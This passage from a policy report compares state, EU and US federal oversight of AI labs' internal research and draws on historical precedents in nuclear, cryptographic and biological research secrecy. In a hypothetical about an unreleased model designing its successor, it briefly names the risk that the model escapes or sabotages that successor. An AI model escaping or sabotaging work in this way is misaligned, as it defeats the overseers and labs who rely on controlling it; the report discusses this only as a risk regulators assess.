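| Who gets internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |
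| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits, with the start delayed until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires labs to describe how they use outside assessors.

California added two laws on the subject in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, and California laws usually take effect the following January, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The register does not have to exist until 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. These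 laws could make competent auditors easier to find, but they appear to let labs decide whether to hire one.

### Where the EU's rules begin

The EU's AI Act generally excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. According to its preamble, a model should not count as on the market if a company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under this wording, a lab could argue that a research model qualifies, and a regulator could answer that a model is essential to a product if it designs the product's next version.

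A lab that intends to sell a model in Europe has duties much earlier. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Labs plan their computing budgets in advance, so this notice could arrive before training ends. The Commission would then learn that a large model exists or soon will, but not necessarily that the lab plans to use it for AI research.

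Developers of such models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California requires public reports at release, while comparable disclosures in the EU go directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Every signatory to its safety and security chapter must assess the risk of loss of control. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that could contribute to systemic risk, while the state laws do not mention the subject directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

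The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and require its developer to reduce risks or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far more than any of the three states can impose. But withdrawing a model from that market has little effect if a lab runs it only for its own researchers in California.

### What Washington asks for

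The US federal government used to require companies to notify it at the research stage. President Biden's October 2023 executive order told companies to report plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations, under the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

His own order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, relies on cooperation. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), it strengthens cybersecurity for federal systems and critical infrastructure, sets up a voluntary framework for labs to work with the government before release, and toughens enforcement of existing laws against AI-assisted computer crime. The order encourages labs to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models. It also states that it is not intended to require a license or advance government approval to develop or publish models, according to Davis Wright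 Tremaine (2026).

The government gets 30 days to review a model, less than some in the industry had expected, PBS reports. Trump had declined to sign an earlier version of the measure on 21 May because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. A month may be enough to test a model for dangerous hacking skills, but the review depends on a planned release, so a lab that doesn't plan to release a model has no reason to start the process.

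The government's main technical body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. If the center finds a dangerous capability, it can tell the lab, but it has no power to block a release or an internal deployment.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If a company reads them broadly, these commitments could cover internal research, which the June order doesn't. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called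 it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. On 4 October, he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

As of early October 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring labs to report on internal AI research, though proposals for one exist. A federal law could also displace state laws such as SB 53, which gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so labs still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

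### Does any law cover publishing a method?

American law generally allows a lab to publish a training method. Export rules come closest to restricting this, because they can cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Emailing controlled technology to someone abroad counts as an export, and explaining it to a foreign colleague in an American office can count as one too.

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, do not apply to most unclassified technology once its owner has made it public without restricting who may pass it on. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily share and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. A frontier lab that plans to keep a method secret can't easily use the fundamental research exclusion, but it can qualify for the publication exclusion by publishing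 the method.

The rules are stricter about sharing research privately with a foreign competitor than about publishing it. This makes some sense, because a rule against publishing would restrict speech and prevent scientists from checking each other's work. Courts have also been suspicious of government orders that stop people from publishing. But the exclusion for published research applies regardless of how much a paper would speed up AI development. Even a private transfer of an ordinary machine-learning algorithm usually needs no licence, unless the recipient is under sanctions or plans a prohibited use, such as work on weapons.

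In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted weights that anyone could already download, and it did not control training methods as such. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. As of October 2026, no general control on model weights is known to have replaced it. Older restrictions on dealings with sanctioned parties and military users still apply.

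Under trade secret law, an employee who publishes a secret training method without permission risks a lawsuit, even if they think the public should have it. The state AI laws don't require labs to publish such methods, and all three let labs redact trade secrets from the documents they must publish.

### One lab, one unreleased model

Suppose a lab in San Francisco finishes training a model in January 2027. The model is above every computing threshold, and the lab has more than $500 million in revenue. The lab has no plan to sell the model and uses it to design a successor.

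| Authority | What it would learn, and when | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment of internal use, normally within three months | Nothing that stops the work; the attorney general can seek penalties for a missing summary or a broken framework |
| New York's AI office | The same kind of summary, if the lab develops or runs the model partly in New York | Further reporting, if it writes new rules |
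| Illinois's emergency management agency | A summary, possibly from 2027; a redacted audit report from 2028 | Penalties for failing to file a disclosure statement; the attorney general can seek others |
| The European Commission | Possibly nothing while the model stays off the EU market; notice within two weeks if the duty applies | Changes to the model or its withdrawal, if EU law covers it |
| The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Whatever the lab volunteers | Nothing |

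New York's entry in the table depends on where people use the model, because the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A lab could try to avoid the law by giving access only to staff elsewhere, which would be awkward but possible for a company with researchers in New York.

If the lab had sent California its last summary the day before it started using the model, it might not send another for three months. That summary might cover the chance that the model escapes or sabotages its successor, since either could lead to a catastrophe as the law defines one. The lab wouldn't have to report how fast the research was going or who was choosing the experiments.

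The Illinois auditor would be the first outsider with a legal right to check that summary, in 2028 at the earliest. The successor could be finished and in use by then. If the lab decided to sell it, SB 53 would require the lab to publish a report that includes the successor's release date, its intended uses and a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The lab would not have to disclose that another model had designed the successor.

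## What happened when physicists and cryptographers withheld research?

In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing research that could help Germany build an atomic bomb, though no law required it. Forty years later, cryptographers, who design and break codes, agreed to let the US government comment on their papers before publication, after officials had tried more coercive methods. The physicists kept important results out of print for years, while the cryptographers' arrangement seems to have held back very little.

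### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each atom that splits releases particles called neutrons, which split more atoms. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what he did about it from letters, telegrams and interviews. In January 1939, news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium, and Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that it was cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume a chain reaction would work.

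On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research in Paris. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered proposing that nobody publish if uranium released neutrons. According to Weart, the letter was more tentative. In it Szilard suggested that secrecy might be necessary and promised a cable if anyone agreed on it. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium research and didn't mention secrecy, so Joliot had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first. No cable came, and in March the French reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

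Fermi and Szilard's groups had found the same thing independently. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia that month. After a long argument, Fermi went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed to take part despite his doubts.

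Joliot turned down the proposed secrecy pact within about a week. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, that the reason was apparently a single letter that had reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart found more reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. A mistaken American press release made it look as if the main result was already leaking. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia.

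On 22 April the French published an estimate that each split atom released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously. Three German scientists wrote to their government about them in two separate letters, and George Thomson warned the British government. The paper probably led both countries to start official programmes sooner, but it's hard to know by how much, because the discovery of fission was already public.

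### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld his paper on how a reactor might work, and he suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications that would have established their reputations. A government committee on uranium did nothing about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

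A paper in the *Physical Review* in June 1940 finally settled the matter. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported that they had made a new element, neptunium, from uranium. Neptunium decays into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, but the two men had not connected their work with fission. Louis Turner of Princeton had predicted the same sequence a few weeks earlier, and Szilard had persuaded him to withhold his paper. Scientists as far away as Britain protested about the Berkeley paper.

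Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, in April according to Smyth and around the beginning of June according to Weart. He then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones and let only a limited number of researchers see the rest. Breit told editors that he expected to publish everything eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government participation.

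Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted two papers on the discovery of plutonium in early 1941, and the *Physical Review* printed them in April 1946. The journal's editor, John Tate, had first given Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop them, according to letters in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Condon answered that more delay would do "actual harm" to research. Another physicist, Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee, thought that Tate had no legal duty to consult anyone but would be wise to do so. The discoverers still received credit after the five-year delay, and two of them, Seaborg and McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

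### Did silence about graphite mislead Germany?

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson took measurements showing that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons, so graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, also asked.

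German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned instead to heavy water, which is rare, and never got enough. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's number could have led them to a different approach, and that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

The first half of this claim is plausible, because a published American figure would at least have led the Germans to check theirs. But Mark Walker's 1989 history of the German project, *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power*, casts doubt on how much difference the figure would have made. In his account, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities could explain the bad result, and army officials chose heavy water because they thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. If so, Fermi's number would have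 strengthened the case for graphite without removing the main obstacle, which was its cost. A working reactor would also have been only the first step towards a bomb, which took the United States an enormous industrial effort. Secrecy may therefore have kept Germany from building a reactor, but there is much less reason to think that it prevented a German bomb.

### Did the silence alert the Soviet Union?

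According to a popular account that Scientific Russia repeats, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. The authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence confirmed the Western project.

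Flerov's inference was sound, but others could have made it too. TIME reported during those years that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. Soviet spies had also been reporting on the British project since 1941, so Stalin's government would probably have learned of the bomb without Flerov's letter.

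Outsiders learned from the silence that nuclear research mattered, but not what it had found. The Germans had rejected carbon as a moderator and Soviet scientists at first overlooked it, so Fermi's unpublished measurement of carbon would have helped both. An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing on one topic could likewise alert rivals to its importance. Rivals are less likely to notice a new gap if the lab already publishes little on any topic, as several labs now do.

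### Secret from the moment it exists

After the war Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary system with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret unless the government declassifies it, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Lawyers call this "born classified". *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) reported that disclosure carried up to ten years in prison if the person had reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign country, and up to life if the person intended either result.

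The government tested this power against the press in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials argued that public information could become restricted when somebody collected and combined it, and that the article also contained unpublished ideas. They did not accuse Morland of using classified documents. Judge Robert Warren agreed that the article revealed concepts he couldn't find in public, compared them to troop movements in wartime, and blocked publication. His order was a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens and which American courts almost never allow.

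The order lasted about six months. Another source then published the information, and the government asked the court to lift the order (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). The appeals court therefore never decided whether the government can stop a private citizen from publishing restricted data.

No comparable law exists for AI, and one would be hard to write. Congress could define atomic weapons narrowly enough to exclude most of physics, but a law covering "all data concerning the training of AI models" would apply to the daily work of thousands of companies and universities. A definition limited to methods that greatly speed up AI development would be fairer, but an author might not know whether a method qualified until after an expensive test. Morland's case also has a parallel in AI, where a powerful method may consist mostly of published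 ideas in a combination that nobody has tried.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

Until the 1970s, governments did most cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that public research would lead other countries to adopt codes it couldn't break. University researchers thought businesses and private citizens needed good codes too, because they increasingly relied on computers. According to *Keeping Secrets*, a history of the dispute, both concerns "proved prescient".

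In 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting cryptography papers at a coming symposium could violate the law on arms exports. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The institute went ahead. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that their universities would defend them if necessary, and the government prosecuted nobody. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). In 1978 the Justice Department advised that using the export rules to restrain private researchers' cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. Its opinion wasn't binding, and officials kept using the rules elsewhere. In 1982 threats of export penalties forced more than a hundred unclassified papers out of a conference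 on optical engineering, Pierce reports.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must also order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency considers disclosure "detrimental to the national security". The House committee counted between 4,100 and 5,100 such orders in force in most years from 1959 to 1978. It found that no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified.

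George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in 1978 when he sought a patent on an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he violated the order, which gave no reason or route of appeal. The government withdrew it within a few months, after public protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called it a "bureaucratic error" because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He said there would have been no question of an order if Davida had published in academic journals instead of seeking a patent. Three Israeli researchers later received a secrecy order after they had presented their work at conferences. Landau writes in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the NSA itself appears to have helped lift that order.

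AI labs can mostly avoid this law by not filing patent applications. A lab can use a training method inside a data centre for years without anyone outside seeing it, so it loses less by relying on trade secrecy than a device maker would.

### Voluntary review

Inman wanted power over cryptography like the government's power over atomic research, and he also sought a compromise with academics. At his request, the American Council on Education set up a group of nine that included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and couldn't judge for themselves how much secrecy was necessary.

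In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the advice. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that the voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

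Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and that the agency and the authors settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce describes the same system as a failure. He quotes a judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, and notes that one scientist turned down a government grant for fear of NSA control.

The two accounts are more compatible than they look. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 reviews is a substantial number. But some authors would have sent their papers anyway, since the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already gave the NSA all its cryptography results. The researchers most likely to resist could stay out, and nobody knows how many of their papers the agency would have flagged. The NSA complained that a "blockbuster" paper might get through because journals were reviewing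 it at the same time as the agency. The figures show that review could take little effort and be mostly harmless to authors, but not that it protected anything important.

### Bernstein and published code

In the early 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to post the source code of an encryption program online. He sued. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. The judge then ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it gave officials wide discretion and did not guarantee applicants prompt court review.

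Two of three appeals judges agreed in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew their opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003. The case therefore left no binding appeals ruling, though another appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code.

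A law requiring AI researchers to get a licence before publishing a training method would probably meet the same objection. A paper on the method and the code for it both explain an idea to other researchers, which is what persuaded the judges in Bernstein's case. Model weights are harder to classify, because people can run them but can't usefully read them. The rulings wouldn't stop a lab from withholding its own work, since the First Amendment limits only the government.

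### How AI research compares

Fission secrecy was possible partly because so few people could do the work. In early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the key neutron experiments, which required a strong radioactive source and unusual skill. Similarly, few AI companies can test a training method on the largest models, so an agreement among them would cover many of the results that matter most. But even with so few groups in 1939, one refusal was enough to defeat the secrecy plan. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and an American pact would not bind them. Research on AI agents is even harder to contain, because a small company with paid access to a model can do it.

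The physicists also agreed on whom they were hiding results from. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". American AI labs have something like a common adversary in China, or at least their government often treats it as one, and this gives them a shared reason to protect their methods from theft. But day to day, they compete with each other. Breit could share a withheld paper with selected physicists at other laboratories because they were on the same side. An AI lab that did this would be helping the competitors it was trying to keep the research from.

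Breit's committee was meant to keep results from Germany while Americans built a bomb as fast as they could, and it served that purpose well. Someone who worries about one hostile country getting a training method first could reasonably copy it. But the precedent is discouraging for anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast everywhere, because the physicists' secrecy did nothing to slow the leading programme.

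Scarce materials made the physicists' secrets more valuable. A country that learned graphite would work in a reactor still had to make tonnes of it at extraordinary purity, which gave other countries time even after a leak. Limited access to advanced chips holds back some AI developers similarly, but rival frontier labs already have the chips and could apply a leaked method within weeks or months. Cryptographers needed little more than a computer and mathematical skill, so others could use an idea as soon as it was public. AI research is closer to fission when it requires a giant training run, and to cryptography when it produces a change to an agent's software that needs little compute.

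Authors' trust in the reviewer may be the easiest condition to design for. Breit was a fellow physicist, and he promised authors that they would still get credit for being first. The encrypted repository that Wasil and colleagues propose would offer AI researchers much the same assurance. The NSA knew at least as much about codes as the authors did, but it also wanted to keep foreign codes breakable, and Leonard Adleman, one of the best-known cryptographers, said he wouldn't take its money. An AI lab's own review board has a similar conflict of interest, and a rival's experts would have a worse one. An outside evaluator with no product to sell, such as METR, could come closer to Breit's position, although METR relies on labs for access.

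The reviewer must also be able to recognise an important paper. McMillan and Abelson didn't realise that their result was a step towards the bomb, but physicists who knew of Turner's prediction saw it immediately. A reviewer of AI research who sees unpublished work from several labs might notice a similar connection between two harmless-looking results from different labs, whereas a reviewer inside one lab would see only one of them.

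## How is dangerous biology reviewed, and does the review work?

The physicists and cryptographers mostly argued over results that already existed. Biologists have also tried to decide which experiments should happen, at first by agreement among themselves and later through US government research grants. Much of this work is dual-use research, which has legitimate aims but could produce results that someone uses to cause serious harm. Early review gives reviewers more choices than late review, but the US system has examined few projects, and officials have struggled to define which projects it covers.

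### The 1974 pause and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held off when colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

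The committee had no power to enforce the pause, but nobody is known to have broken it. It lasted seven months, until about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Most were biologists, with a few lawyers and journalists. They replaced the pause with graded precautions, under which riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits, including some with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Only a handful of participants voted against the organisers' draft.

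The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. Universities that do this research with NIH money must still follow them, according to a comparison of the old and proposed rules by NIH (2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a draft replacement that would cover all biohazards instead of only recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA, and would reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

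Asilomar's organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. This probably helped the participants agree within four days, but it also meant they discussed accidents and said little about misuse. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose and then lift the pause. Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the same objection in 1976, when it halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a citizens' board studied the risks. Cambridge then made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies, which the NIH couldn't do.

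The feared accidents didn't happen, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. Some biologists concluded that the original fear was exaggerated. Even if they were right, the seven-month delay was a fairly small loss, and it gave scientists time to start assessing the risk.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded research groups made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people.

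Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam introduced three mutations into H5N1 and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, until it could infect animals in neighbouring cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put a mutated H5N1 gene into the much milder virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic. Ferrets that caught either virus through the air survived. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

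The US government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts who can only give advice. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

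The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some further clarification. The revisions made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air, and the board had heard more about how the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains in birds. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence.

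The board had only poor options by the time it saw the papers. The viruses were already in freezers, so withholding the papers couldn't prevent a laboratory accident. The journals' reviewers had read the methods, and Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had a good reason to want to know the mutations, but no system existed for sharing the details only with them, and officials couldn't set one up quickly. The board therefore had to choose between publishing the details for everyone and withholding them from people who needed them.

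A reviewer of the original grant applications could have refused the money or asked for a weakened strain, a safer experiment, or an agreement about publication. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson claims that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the controversy began. He has campaigned against this research for years and is a harsh critic of the NIH. He also points out that its leaders defended the work in the *Washington Post* in December 2011, months before anyone else could read the papers. The NIH had already paid for the experiments, so it was hardly a neutral judge of them.

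### The rules that followed

As the board met in March 2012, the US government issued its first policy on reviewing the dual-use biology it funds, and it has changed the rules repeatedly since.

| Year | What the government did | Research covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Told agencies to review the dual-use research they funded, and extended this duty to universities in 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
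| 2014 | Paused new funding | Experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | Lifted the pause and added a review by the health department | Work likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen |
| 2024 | Merged the earlier policies into a broader one, due to start in May 2025 | A longer list of pathogens, plus possible pandemic pathogens |
| 2025 | Ordered an end to funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible |
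| 2026 | Banned federal funding for such research | Seven outcomes, with any pathogen or biological toxin |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of it is harmless, so the policy disputes are about research that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people, animals or crops.

The 2014 pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories, none of which involved the Fouchier or Kawaoka viruses. It lasted more than three years and stopped about 20 projects, though the NIH soon let roughly half of them resume. Under the 2017 framework that replaced it, NIH staff decided which proposals to send to the health department's reviewers. By 2021 those reviewers had examined only three projects. The department cleared new experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing it, and *Science* revealed the decision in 2019.

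President Trump signed his order on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported in September that the office had missed that deadline. The new policy came more than ten months late.

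The NIH ended its support for dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign groups in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspended its support for the rest of this work, according to the University of Maine. About 40 projects stopped in 2025, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis can kill, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for rules meant to prevent pandemics.

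These projects were still on hold in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lifts the suspension once agencies have issued detailed guidance and a new review body exists. One passage of the policy sets the deadline for the guidance at around 17 November, and another sets it in January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the guidance as pending.

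### How a project gets approved

Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the scientist who leads a project is the first person to judge it. Before applying for a grant, that scientist must state in writing whether the work could lead to any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
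- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The work must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example by overwhelming hospitals or damaging agriculture. No federal agency may fund a project that seeks such an outcome, achieves it, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. A project that only might produce such an outcome counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and agencies can still fund it after review.

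For a project in this second group, the scientist and a university panel of at least five experts write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, they add a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work from crossing the line. A university official certifies the application. A single new federal body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, should then make a recommendation within 90 days, and the agency decides whether to fund the project.

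Review continues after a grant is awarded. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly seems to cross the line must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. False statements could also lead to claims under the law against defrauding the government, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

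The weakest point is probably the scientist's first written statement. Each year the federal body may randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements that say a project is harmless, so a wrong one has at least a 75% chance of not being audited that year. Agencies are supposed to check every statement on proposals they may fund, but the scientist usually knows the experiment best and also wants the grant.

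The boundary between banned and reviewable work is also vague. Officials define "potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, but they don't define "substantial". *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

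The rules for computer-based work are much looser. A scientist with a federal grant may use software to design a new pathogen unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. Otherwise, the ban applies only when somebody plans to make the pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlights the policy's plan for a group of officials to follow developments in AI and biology without yet restricting them.

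### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists called in *Science* for limits on mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same forms to build their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists warned that immune systems might not recognise it and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. It might then spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

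They thought the technology was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria or fund the work unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They didn't want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs. Kate Adamala, a co-author, had worked towards a mirror cell but stopped.

The warning soon affected policy. The 2026 US rules bar federal funding for creating mirror organisms, though only in a footnote. 虎嗅网 reports that no government had passed a law against the research and that some scientists opposed a ban at this stage. A ban on the organism does not settle when a laboratory should stop, because some steps towards a mirror cell have other uses.

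The mirror-life scientists had an easier task than the flu board because no one had a finished result to publish or a product to sell, and few careers depended on the final step. Their warning led a funder to set a limit before an applicant had a strong interest in fighting it. It's too early to say that the warning prevented anything, since nobody could have built the organism by 2026 anyway.

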